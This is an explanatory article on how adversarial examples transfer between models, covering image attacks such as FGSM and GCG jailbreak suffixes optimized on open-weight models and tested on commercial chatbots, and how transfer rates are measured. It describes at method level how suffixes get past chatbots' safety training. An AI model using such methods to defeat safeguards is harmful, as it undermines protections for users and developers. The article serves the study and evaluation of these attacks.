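# Transfer rates of adversarial examples between models

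## What a transfer rate is and how it is calculated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model fail. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture a label, wrongly labels it an ostrich. For a chatbot, the input is usually a request with extra text attached, and the failure is a reply that the developer trained the model not to give.

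Adversarial examples made on one model often fool others, an effect called transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and saw it even between networks that shared no training images. The transfer rate is the share of examples that transfer, but researchers disagree about which examples to count in the denominator, so one experiment can yield several quite different percentages.

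An attacker makes the adversarial example on the source model (also called the surrogate or substitute), then tries it on the target model, or victim. The attacks described below need white-box access to the source, meaning access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Transfer lets the attacker use that access against a target to which they have only black-box access, with no view of the weights. As Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, attackers can train the source model themselves, possibly on the target's answers to their queries.

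An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to cause a particular one. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a targeted example as transferring only if the target model outputs the label the attacker chose. This is harder to achieve, so targeted and untargeted rates do not belong in the same ranking.

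### How attackers make the examples

Much of the evidence on images uses the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and x* the altered image. J is the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, ε. The attack takes one gradient computation. It works with a tiny ε because the small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed.

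ε controls the size of the alteration. A larger value fools models more often but makes the change easier for a person to notice, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the scale of the network they attacked, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used 0.25, and people can still read the digits. Other papers state ε on a scale of 0 to 255, so a transfer rate means little unless both ε and its scale are given.

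Iterative versions of the attack take many small steps instead of one. They fool the source model more reliably, and they matter a good deal for how one calculates a transfer rate.

For language models, much of the evidence comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to add to a request. The search is meant to make an affirmative opening more likely, rather than any specific harmful text, on the theory that a reply that starts by agreeing will usually go on to comply. Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by a small amount, so GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps. It then tests a sample of those swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats,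 which often produces a suffix of gibberish.

An attacker can run this search over many requests at once to find a universal suffix, which is one that works on many different requests. A universal suffix may not work on other models. To make that more likely, the attacker can also search over several source models at once, called an ensemble.

### Four answers from one experiment

Suppose a researcher uses a source model to alter 1,000 images, and 800 of the altered images fool the source model. The target model misclassifies 480 of the 1,000 altered images, including 440 of the 800 that fooled the source. Before the alteration, the target already misclassified 50 of the 1,000 images. Of those 50, 40 are among the 800, and the target still misclassifies all 40 after the alteration.

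| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attack success rate (ASR) on the target | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
| Fooling rate, Q/P | 440 / 800 | 55% |
| Q/P without inputs the target already got wrong | (440 − 40) / (800 − 40) = 400 / 760 | 52.6% |
| ΔASR | 48% − 5% | 43 points |

Raw ASR is the share of all attempts that make the target fail. The fooling rate, which is the transfer rate in the strict sense, is Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. Gu and colleagues use "fooling rate" for both measures. They define it as Q/P in their section on evaluation, but in their glossary as the share of images that the target misclassifies, which is raw ASR.

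The choice of count can make a much larger difference than the seven points between 48% and 55%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both counts for one set of experiments. The experiments used two copies of the image classifier Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. With ε at 16 on the 0–255 scale, examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method produced a raw error of 52% on the target copy and a filtered transfer rate of 56%. An iterative attack, which pushed each image toward the label the source copy rated least likely, produced a raw error of 32% and a filtered rate of 13%. The one-step method's rate was therefore about 1.6 times the iterative method's by the raw count and more than four times by the filtered count.

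The filter explains the gap. Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This removes attempts that failed on the source, which raises the rate, and the one-step method fails on the source quite often. It also removes images that the source got wrong from the start. Similar models tend to stumble over the same pictures, so many of the target's ordinary mistakes go with them, which lowers the rate. The iterative attack fools the source almost every time, leaving only the downward effect. These models misclassify about 22% of unaltered images, so most of that 32% could be error that was there already. (The filter does not check whether the target was right beforehand, so it is still looser than the third row of the table. And although the iterative attack aims at one label, any wrong label on the target counts.)

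The filtered rate applies to an attacker who tests examples on the source model and sends only the ones that fool it, while raw error applies to one who alters every image and sends them all.

Raw ASR without a baseline can suggest transfer where there is none. Szegedy and colleagues tested a deliberately constrained linear digit classifier that misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. It misclassified 21.1% of the same images when they were altered to fool a small neural network. The raw ASR is 21%, but the attack did not increase the classifier's error rate.

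ΔASR corrects for this by subtracting the failure rate without the attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use it for language models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and set negative values to zero, so a suffix that makes a model safer scores the same as one that has no effect. The subtraction matters at least as much for language models as for image classifiers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Without any attack, these prompts "succeeded" 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time against Vicuna 7B. Many of them were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

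ΔASR does not measure whether a suffix worked on the source model it came from. If it never did, a ΔASR of zero on the target cannot be used to judge transfer.

### What else moves the figure for language models

A program can check a classifier's answer against an image's known label, but a judge has to decide whether a chatbot has complied, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured transfer rate.

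The simplest judge checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. Meade and colleagues call this method "brittle" and reprint the list that Zou and colleagues used, which includes "I cannot" but also the single word "illegal". A reply that complies and then remarks that the deed is illegal therefore counts as a refusal, while an off-topic reply counts as a success if it has none of the listed phrases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges with expert labels on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. Phrase matching has a false-positive rate of 23%, and a judge built on BERT, a small older language model, misses 74% of the real successes.

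Larger judge models also make errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, scored the same replies with a dedicated classifier and with three general-purpose language models. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. For the language models, 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would report about 117 successes and the least sensitive language model about 7. Studies must also choose what counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes replies that human labellers marked "partially successful", and a stricter study would not.

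Using the same judge throughout does not make the errors cancel. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two target models that each truly fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model's replies, the measured rate is 60%. With 76% and 16% on the other's, it is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. This bears directly on transfer studies, which compare one target with another. The same authors cite a case in which two judges often mistook the safe replies of Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, an error that was rare on other models.

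The transfer rate also depends on the number of replies sampled per request. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. Chouldechova and colleagues take this value of K from a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, but counted the best of 392 replies per request for its own attack and a single reply for GCG. They also resampled plain prompts, with no attack, 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as harmful.

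Sometimes the rule changes within a single table. Zou and colleagues took one deterministic reply from the GPT and Claude models but eight replies from Google's PaLM-2. They counted a PaLM-2 attack as a success if any of the eight was harmful. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of eight is harmful is 57%. More replies also give the judge more chances to err, a problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises for attacks that generate many candidates. With a false-positive rate of 23% and independent errors, eight harmless replies would yield at least one false success 88% of the time.

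The transfer rate also depends on how results from different suffixes are combined. Suppose three suffixes succeed on 10%, 20% and 45% of requests. Their mean is 25% and the best scores 45%. If a request counts as broken when any of the three works, the rate is between 45% and 75%, depending on how much their successes overlap. Meade and colleagues report means over three suffixes. Zou and colleagues report the best of several in some places and count any that works in others. On GPT-3.5, counting any that works raised the rate from 47.4% for one suffix to 86.6%. They call this method an "ensemble", but it is unrelated to an ensemble of source models.

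### Reading a source-by-target matrix

Studies with several models usually present their results as a grid, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Szegedy and colleagues published some of the earliest of these grids, including the one below. Networks 1 and 2 have layers of different sizes but were trained on the same 30,000 digits. Network 3 has the same design as network 1 and was trained on a different 30,000.

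| Made on ↓ / tried on → | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Network 2 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Network 3 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The diagonal holds the white-box results, where source and target are the same model. It is 100% here because the researchers kept adjusting each image until it fooled its source, so raw ASR and Q/P are equal. In other studies the diagonal is lower, and the other rates in a row are best compared with it. The noise row is a baseline. All three networks misread about 2% of unaltered test digits, so the attack accounts for less than four percentage points of the 5.9% in the top right corner.

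The grid is not symmetric. Examples from network 1 fooled network 2 in 26.2% of cases, and examples from network 2 fooled network 1 in 6.25%. The two rates can differ because each comes from a different set of images tried on a different model. One target may be harder to fool, or one source may produce examples that barely fool even the source itself. The second reason seems to account for most of the gap here, because when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the alterations by about 40% on average, the rates rose to 98% and 96% respectively. In other pairs, the target's resistance is the more likely cause. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit network with one trained on adversarial examples. Examples from the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, against 40.9% in the other direction.

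A target model's transfer rate deserves some suspicion if it hardly varies with the source model. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested attacks on medical images across four convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. ResNet50 failed on 72.0% to 73.5% of the images whichever other network was the source, and Inception-v3 on 81.2% to 82.4%. Raising ε sixteenfold increased the average rate between models only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The authors conclude that attack success has little to do with the size of the alteration. But they used networks with ImageNet weights, without further training on the medical images, and gave no error rate for the unaltered images. Such networks could well misclassify most of these images without any attack, and raw ASR would count those errors as successes.

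## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

In a controlled experiment, researchers have full access to both the source and target models. They can vary one thing at a time, such as the training data, the type of model or the attack, and measure how the transfer rate changes.

### Handwritten digits

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow ran the broadest of the early comparisons in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They used the MNIST digits and five machine-learning techniques: neural networks, logistic regression (a single linear formula over all the pixels), support vector machines (which set the boundary between classes to leave the widest gap), decision trees (a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels) and nearest neighbours (which gives a new digit the label of the most similar training digits).

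Papernot and colleagues first kept the technique fixed and varied the data. For each technique, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 digits, made 10,000 adversarial examples on each model and tested them on the other four. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. The gap between white-box and transfer results was wider for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. The researchers suggest that the wide margin protects support vector machines and that the other two techniques benefit from having no gradient, but they did not test either idea.

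The researchers then trained one model per technique on all 50,000 training digits and tried each model's examples on the others. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%. Logistic regression's examples transferred well. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and the decision tree 87.42%, which helps explain why the researchers also used logistic regression as a source against Amazon's and Google's services. Even a majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

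These ranges may include each model's result on its own examples, in which case the upper ends could be white-box rates. The lower ends may come from the examples made on the decision tree, which are not comparable with the rest. The researchers matched the total change to the pixels at an average of 11.5% for the other sources, but the attack on trees has no setting for size, and its changes averaged 1.05%. If the tree examples transfer badly, the reason could be that their changes are about a tenth as large.

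The other alterations are large, because an ε of 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 allows each pixel's value to change by a quarter of its range or more. On ImageNet, researchers usually allow a change of 16 out of 255, or about 0.06.

### The first ImageNet measurements

Kurakin and colleagues used that smaller limit. They tested the two copies of Inception v3 described earlier, a third copy with a different activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer), and the newer Inception v4. The rates below are their filtered rates.

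| Attack, ε = 16 out of 255 | Between v3 networks | From v3 to v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step fast gradient sign | 56–59% | 47–52% |
| Iterative, away from the correct label | 40–46% | 30–33% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely label | 11–15% | 9–10% |

Changing the activation function made almost no difference, and moving to v4 lowered the transfer rate somewhat. The choice of attack mattered much more than either. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of the source model's weights that another network does not share.

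The transfer rate also rises with ε. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. The source already misclassified almost every example at ε = 8, so the larger alteration mainly increased transfer.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, extended the comparison to 18 ImageNet networks and all 306 pairings of a source with a different target. The networks came from seven architecture families, whose members share a basic design and differ mainly in depth or width. With an untargeted iterative attack, transfer between different depths of the same design was close to 100% for the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but transfer to other families could be far lower. It also depended on direction, as examples from VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2,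 but examples from Inception-v2 worked poorly on the VGG networks. The two VGG networks were unusually good sources under every attack, possibly because later designs were all developed from their plain stack of convolutional layers.

The near-100% figures come from an ε of 0.3, almost five times the limit in the table above. At 0.1 and 0.2 the rates were lower, though the family pattern remained. Some of these networks take larger images than others, so Su and colleagues had to crop the adversarial examples or add a white border before testing them on a network with a different input size. Networks in one family often take the same size, so part of the drop between families could come from the cropping.

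An earlier study gives another reason to doubt that the family rule always holds. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 pictures that all five classified correctly, so that ordinary errors would not be counted as transfer. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the examples made from VGG-16, compared with 82% and 79% of those made from the two deeper ResNets. These differences are too small to be meaningful with 100 pictures, but under the family rule the ResNet examples should have fooled ResNet-50 clearly more often.

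### Why targeted attacks transferred so rarely

Liu and colleagues also made targeted examples from the same 100 images. These produced the chosen label every time on the network used to make them, and 0% to 4% of the time on another network. Larger alterations did not raise the second rate.

To see why, the researchers altered a picture of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. For each of five networks, they mapped the label assigned to every combination of the two alterations, with the original picture at the centre. On all five maps, the correct label covers only a limited area around the centre, and the edges of these areas nearly coincide. An alteration large enough to make one network mislabel the picture will therefore usually make the others mislabel it too, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

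Farther out, the maps differ in which wrong label applies, even among the three ResNets. A targeted example has to land in the region of one particular label, and that region may be elsewhere or missing on another network. No map contained more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. This also helps explain why one-step targeted attacks, which can move only along a single line, mostly failed on the source model itself. The maps cover only one picture, so they illustrate the explanation more than they establish it. Attacking several source models together raised the targeted transfer rate sharply, but that result is better discussed with the tests on commercial systems.

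### What newer attacks have changed

The rates so far are for attacks from 2016 to 2018. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks about a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same ε of 16/255 and, in most cases, ResNet-50 as the source model. The table gives the error rates of the source model and four target models. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

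| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step fast gradient sign | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

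Much of the improvement comes from reducing the overfitting that Kurakin and colleagues suspected. Momentum carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Many later methods combine gradients from several altered versions of the image, or from points near it, so that the adversarial example depends less on the particular features of one network.

Differences in architecture limit transfer much less when the attack is stronger. Under the basic iterative attack, VGG-16 fails about five times as often as ViT, but under OPS, the best-performing attack, the gap between them is only eight percentage points. Ordinary mistakes can explain very little of ViT's 90.6% failure rate under OPS, because ViT fails on only 7.5% of the images under the weakest attack.

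In the last column, the adversarially trained network's error rate stays between 39.7% and 49.7% across all 27 attacks in the benchmark's gradient-based group, while ViT's ranges from 7.5% to 68.4%. Wang and colleagues don't report error rates on unaltered images, but adversarially trained networks often make many mistakes on those, so most of the 40% is probably not due to transfer. The results for targeted attacks fit this reading. Every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS (45.2%) has a success rate of 0.3% or less on this network, and an ordinary mistake seldom matches the attacker's chosen label.

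On undefended networks, targeted transfer is no longer rare. The best attack, L2T, produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of the pictures across seven target networks, and it altered the pictures less than the 2016 attacks, which succeeded on 0% to 4%. (The paper's text ranks a different method, Everywhere Attack, first, but L2T has higher rates on all seven networks in the paper's table.) The low rates in 2016 were evidently due to the attacks of the time as much as to the networks.

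The benchmark also shows that comparisons between papers have been unreliable. Several attacks presented as improvements do worse than older ones. AI-FGTM, for instance, averages 36.3% over the 13 networks, against 52.7% for the earlier VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame weak baselines and comparisons between different kinds of attack. They recommend that everyone use the same updated ResNet weights, which make the networks harder to fool. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because some published results rely on pixel values that such files cannot store.

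DI, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, ranks differently in two benchmarks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) compares 23 attacks against 11 defences and reports that DI beats all the similar attacks that followed it. In the 2026 benchmark, 13 of the 18 other attacks of this kind beat DI. Computation may partly explain the difference, because many recent attacks calculate several gradients at each step while DI calculates one, and the 2025 study compares attacks under fair settings within each category. In the 2026 benchmark, a variant of DI that averages several resized copies scores 68.1%, against 49.6% for DI.

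### Adversarially trained models as sources

Adversarial training is meant to make a model harder to fool, but it also seems to make the model a better source of adversarial examples that transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues' early digit experiment suggested this, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested it on ImageNet in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures but measured transfer using only four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They report the targets' accuracy, so a lower figure means more transfer. The accuracy on unaltered pictures is an average of their figures for the individual targets.

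| Source → target | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |
| Adversarially trained → ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |

Awad and colleagues emphasize the 13.2% and conclude that adversarially trained models are especially good at attacking one another. That claim is weakened by the targets' accuracy before the attack. Adversarially trained sources lower the accuracy of both kinds of target by the same number of points, and the 13.2% is so low partly because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate to begin with. As a share of original accuracy, those targets still lose more, at 80% against 66% for ordinary targets. The poor performance of ordinary sources against adversarially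 trained targets is more striking. Against ordinary targets, adversarially trained sources do only about six points better than ordinary ones.

Even that gain disappears when the source and target belong to the same model family. Adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while those from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 cut it only to 11.95%. Ordinary sources also did better in transfers from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and from a small vision transformer to a larger one. An attacker who knows the target's family would therefore do better with an ordinary model from that family, and otherwise with an adversarially trained source.

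### Why adversarial examples transfer at all

Similar weights cannot fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between ImageNet models. Goodfellow and colleagues' early explanation was that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so an alteration that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles to each other. The steepest direction for one network is therefore nearly flat for another, at least for a very small step.

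Tramèr and colleagues offer a way round this: a model has many directions of attack, and two models need to share only some of them. Their argument starts from the gradient. A small alteration r raises the loss by about r · ∇J. If r has length ε, the largest possible rise is ε‖∇J‖, which the attacker gets by moving straight along the gradient. But suppose the model already fails when the loss rises by some smaller amount γ. Then each direction has to achieve only a fraction of the maximum:

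α = γ / (ε‖∇J‖)

In a space of d dimensions (one per pixel, for a grey picture), the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all achieve this fraction is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of the gradient along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖∇J‖². Each direction needs a component of at least α‖∇J‖, which adds at least α²‖∇J‖² to that sum, so there can be at most 1/α² directions. Rotating the directions until the gradient has an equal component along each one achieves this maximum. When α is 1, the gradient's own direction is the only one, and when α is 0.2, there are 25.

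(The paper prints the fraction for α upside down, and its next sentence also reverses the effects of γ and ε. A larger ε gives more directions and a larger γ gives fewer. The theorem and its proof are unaffected.)

The formula assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, so Tramèr and colleagues checked the directions on real networks trained on MNIST. They allowed alterations of length 5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With two fully connected networks, an older and simpler design, an average of 44.28 directions per digit fooled the source, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, which are much closer to what people use for images, the figures were 15.18 and 2.24. The share of directions that transfer therefore falls from 56% to 15%. Still, random mixtures of the convolutional source's directions fooled the target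 63% of the time.

They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Starting from a digit, they moved in a straight line until each model's classification changed, and compared the distances. Along the adversarial direction, an ordinary network's classification changed after an average distance of 1.64. The boundary of a second ordinary network was 0.32 away from that point, and that of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 away. A typical alteration has a length of 5, so it overshoots both boundaries even in the adversarially trained case, where the total is 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27. This explains transfer even if the models' gradients don't match. However, 5 is a generous length, because their logistic regression model changes its classification after a move of only about 4 toward the nearest digit of another class. Examples made on support vector machines were an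 exception, because the gaps between boundaries were much larger.

Some transfer may come from the data rather than the models. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average images of a 3 and a 7, then shifted every digit toward the average of the other class without using any model. They prove that this shift will fool a classifier at least some of the time under two main conditions. The classifier must rely enough on the difference between the class averages, as they appear in its internal features, and those features must roughly preserve the shift. With a shift of length 4, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network, which does not meet the second condition, fell from 99.9% to 76%.

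Another explanation is that the models learn the same features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that image collections contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. Models trained on similar data pick up the same patterns, so an alteration that reverses them fools all of these models. Awad and colleagues also explain their result by shared features, but of nearly the opposite kind. On a picture of an ostrich, their adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that alterations aimed at meaningful parts of the object carry over to more models. Both accounts can be right, because transfer depends on the models sharing a feature, whether or not people can see it. But the ostrich is an illustration, and a direct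 test would have to change the features while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them at a rate above 60%. Then they changed two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel predicts anything by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and get the right answer every time. After retraining, small alterations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one had no effect on the other. An attacker had to combine the two kinds of alteration to fool both models at once.

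## Tests on commercial systems

With a commercial system, the researcher usually sees only the answers, which makes transfer rates harder to interpret than in a controlled experiment.

### Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google

In 2016 Amazon and Google both offered services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then classified new inputs on request. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to both services. Each service produced a classifier that was about 92% accurate and whose workings the researchers could not see. The companies built and hosted these target classifiers, but nobody relied on them to read digits.

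Papernot and colleagues used the target to label 100 images of digits and trained a small source model on the labels. They then shifted each image in a direction that changed the source model's output, used the target to label the shifted images, and retrained the source model. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds take 100 × 2³ = 800 queries and six take 6,400. A refined version adds only a sample of the new images after the third round and needs 2,000 queries for six rounds.

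| Source model | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Neural network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The success rates of 96.19% against Amazon's classifier and 88.94% against Google's were measured on 10,000 altered digits, with ε at 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The classifiers misread about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack accounts for roughly 88 percentage points of Amazon's rate and 81 of Google's. The attacker had already queried the target hundreds of times, so these rates don't measure transfer from an independently built model.

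Papernot and colleagues also tried a defence, adding adversarial examples to the training digits and having Google's service train a new classifier. Adversarial examples made with a new neural network fooled this classifier 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six, which is worse than before the defence.

### Adversarial suffixes on chatbots in 2023

Zou and colleagues made their suffixes without querying the commercial systems. They ran GCG twice, with different random seeds, on the 7B and 13B versions of the open-weight model Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests.

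| Target model | No attack | Best single suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (claude-instant-1) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2, eight replies per request | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last column is the other three joined together. Alone, it scored 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, because GPT-4 often failed to parse the input and responded with a request for clarification. The best single suffix also differs by target. On GPT-4, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes scored 34.5%, and the suffix made on all four models scored 29.1%. An attacker who must choose one suffix in advance would get somewhat lower scores than those in the middle column.

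The paper gives its headline figures as 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, and as "up to 84%" for the two models in another. Just asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase raised its rate from 8.0% to 13.1%, so some of the effect doesn't require an optimised suffix.

Transfer to open-weight models was often higher. Suffixes made only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and the best of the three suffixes succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several models not used in the search. One of these, Pythia-12B, complied almost as often when simply asked to begin its answer agreeably, so its rate is weak evidence of transfer. ChatGLM-6B was much harder to fool than the others.

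A longer search did not always improve transfer. In the run with four source models, the transfer rate rose during the first half, while the loss was falling quickly, and then declined as the loss flattened out. Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffixes overfit to the source models. Kurakin and colleagues suspected the same of iterative image attacks. Zou and colleagues took the lowest-loss suffix from each run after 500 steps, which may not have been the one that transferred best.

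Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models did so badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which would make it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. The Vicuna suffixes fit this explanation, since they succeeded about 34% of the time on both GPT models and 2.6% on Claude 1. The suffix made with both Vicuna and Guanaco fits it less well, because it succeeded more often on Claude 1 (37.6%) than on GPT-4 (29.1%). The researchers propose training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether transfer to the originals improves. They also report that suffixes made on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies transferred best, but this result is an average over several targets, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to fool.

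These target models are all long out of date. Meade and colleagues later found much weaker transfer when they tested GCG suffixes on a range of open-weight models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) has the closest thing to a newer version of the table. It presents a text attack meant to depend less on any one model. The attack's strongest version succeeded on 46.67% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.67% of requests to GPT-5. Seven existing methods scored between 4% and 43% on GPT-4.1, and all seven scored 0% on GPT-5.

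### What each extra source model adds

The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues found that targeted image attacks transfer far better when the attacker uses several source models at once. A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much better. They made targeted examples from 100 photographs with ε at 8/255, using between 1 and 64 image classifiers as sources, and tried them on seven other classifiers. The success rates roughly followed

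ASR = α log T + C

where T is the number of source models. Since log 1 is zero, C is the rate with a single source. With logarithms to base 2, doubling T gives α log₂(2T) + C = α log₂ T + α + C, so every doubling adds the same α percentage points.

Suppose C is 10% and α is 8 points, both invented numbers. Two source models then give 18%, four give 26% and 64 give 58%. Going from 10% to 18% takes one extra model, while going from 50% to 58% takes 32. The formula can't hold for any number of models, because with these numbers it would pass 100% at about 2,400. Liu and colleagues had to shrink ε to 2/255 to see the same pattern in untargeted attacks, because with a larger ε those attacks soon reached 100%.

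The line fits the data approximately, with a mean squared error that corresponds to a typical miss of about five or six percentage points. The rates vary considerably when T is small because they depend heavily on which models the researchers pick. The straight line also appeared only with certain attacks. Averaging the gradients of many networks makes them cancel out, much as one would expect from gradients nearly at right angles to each other, and the older momentum attack gradually stalls. The researchers found the line only with methods that counteract this.

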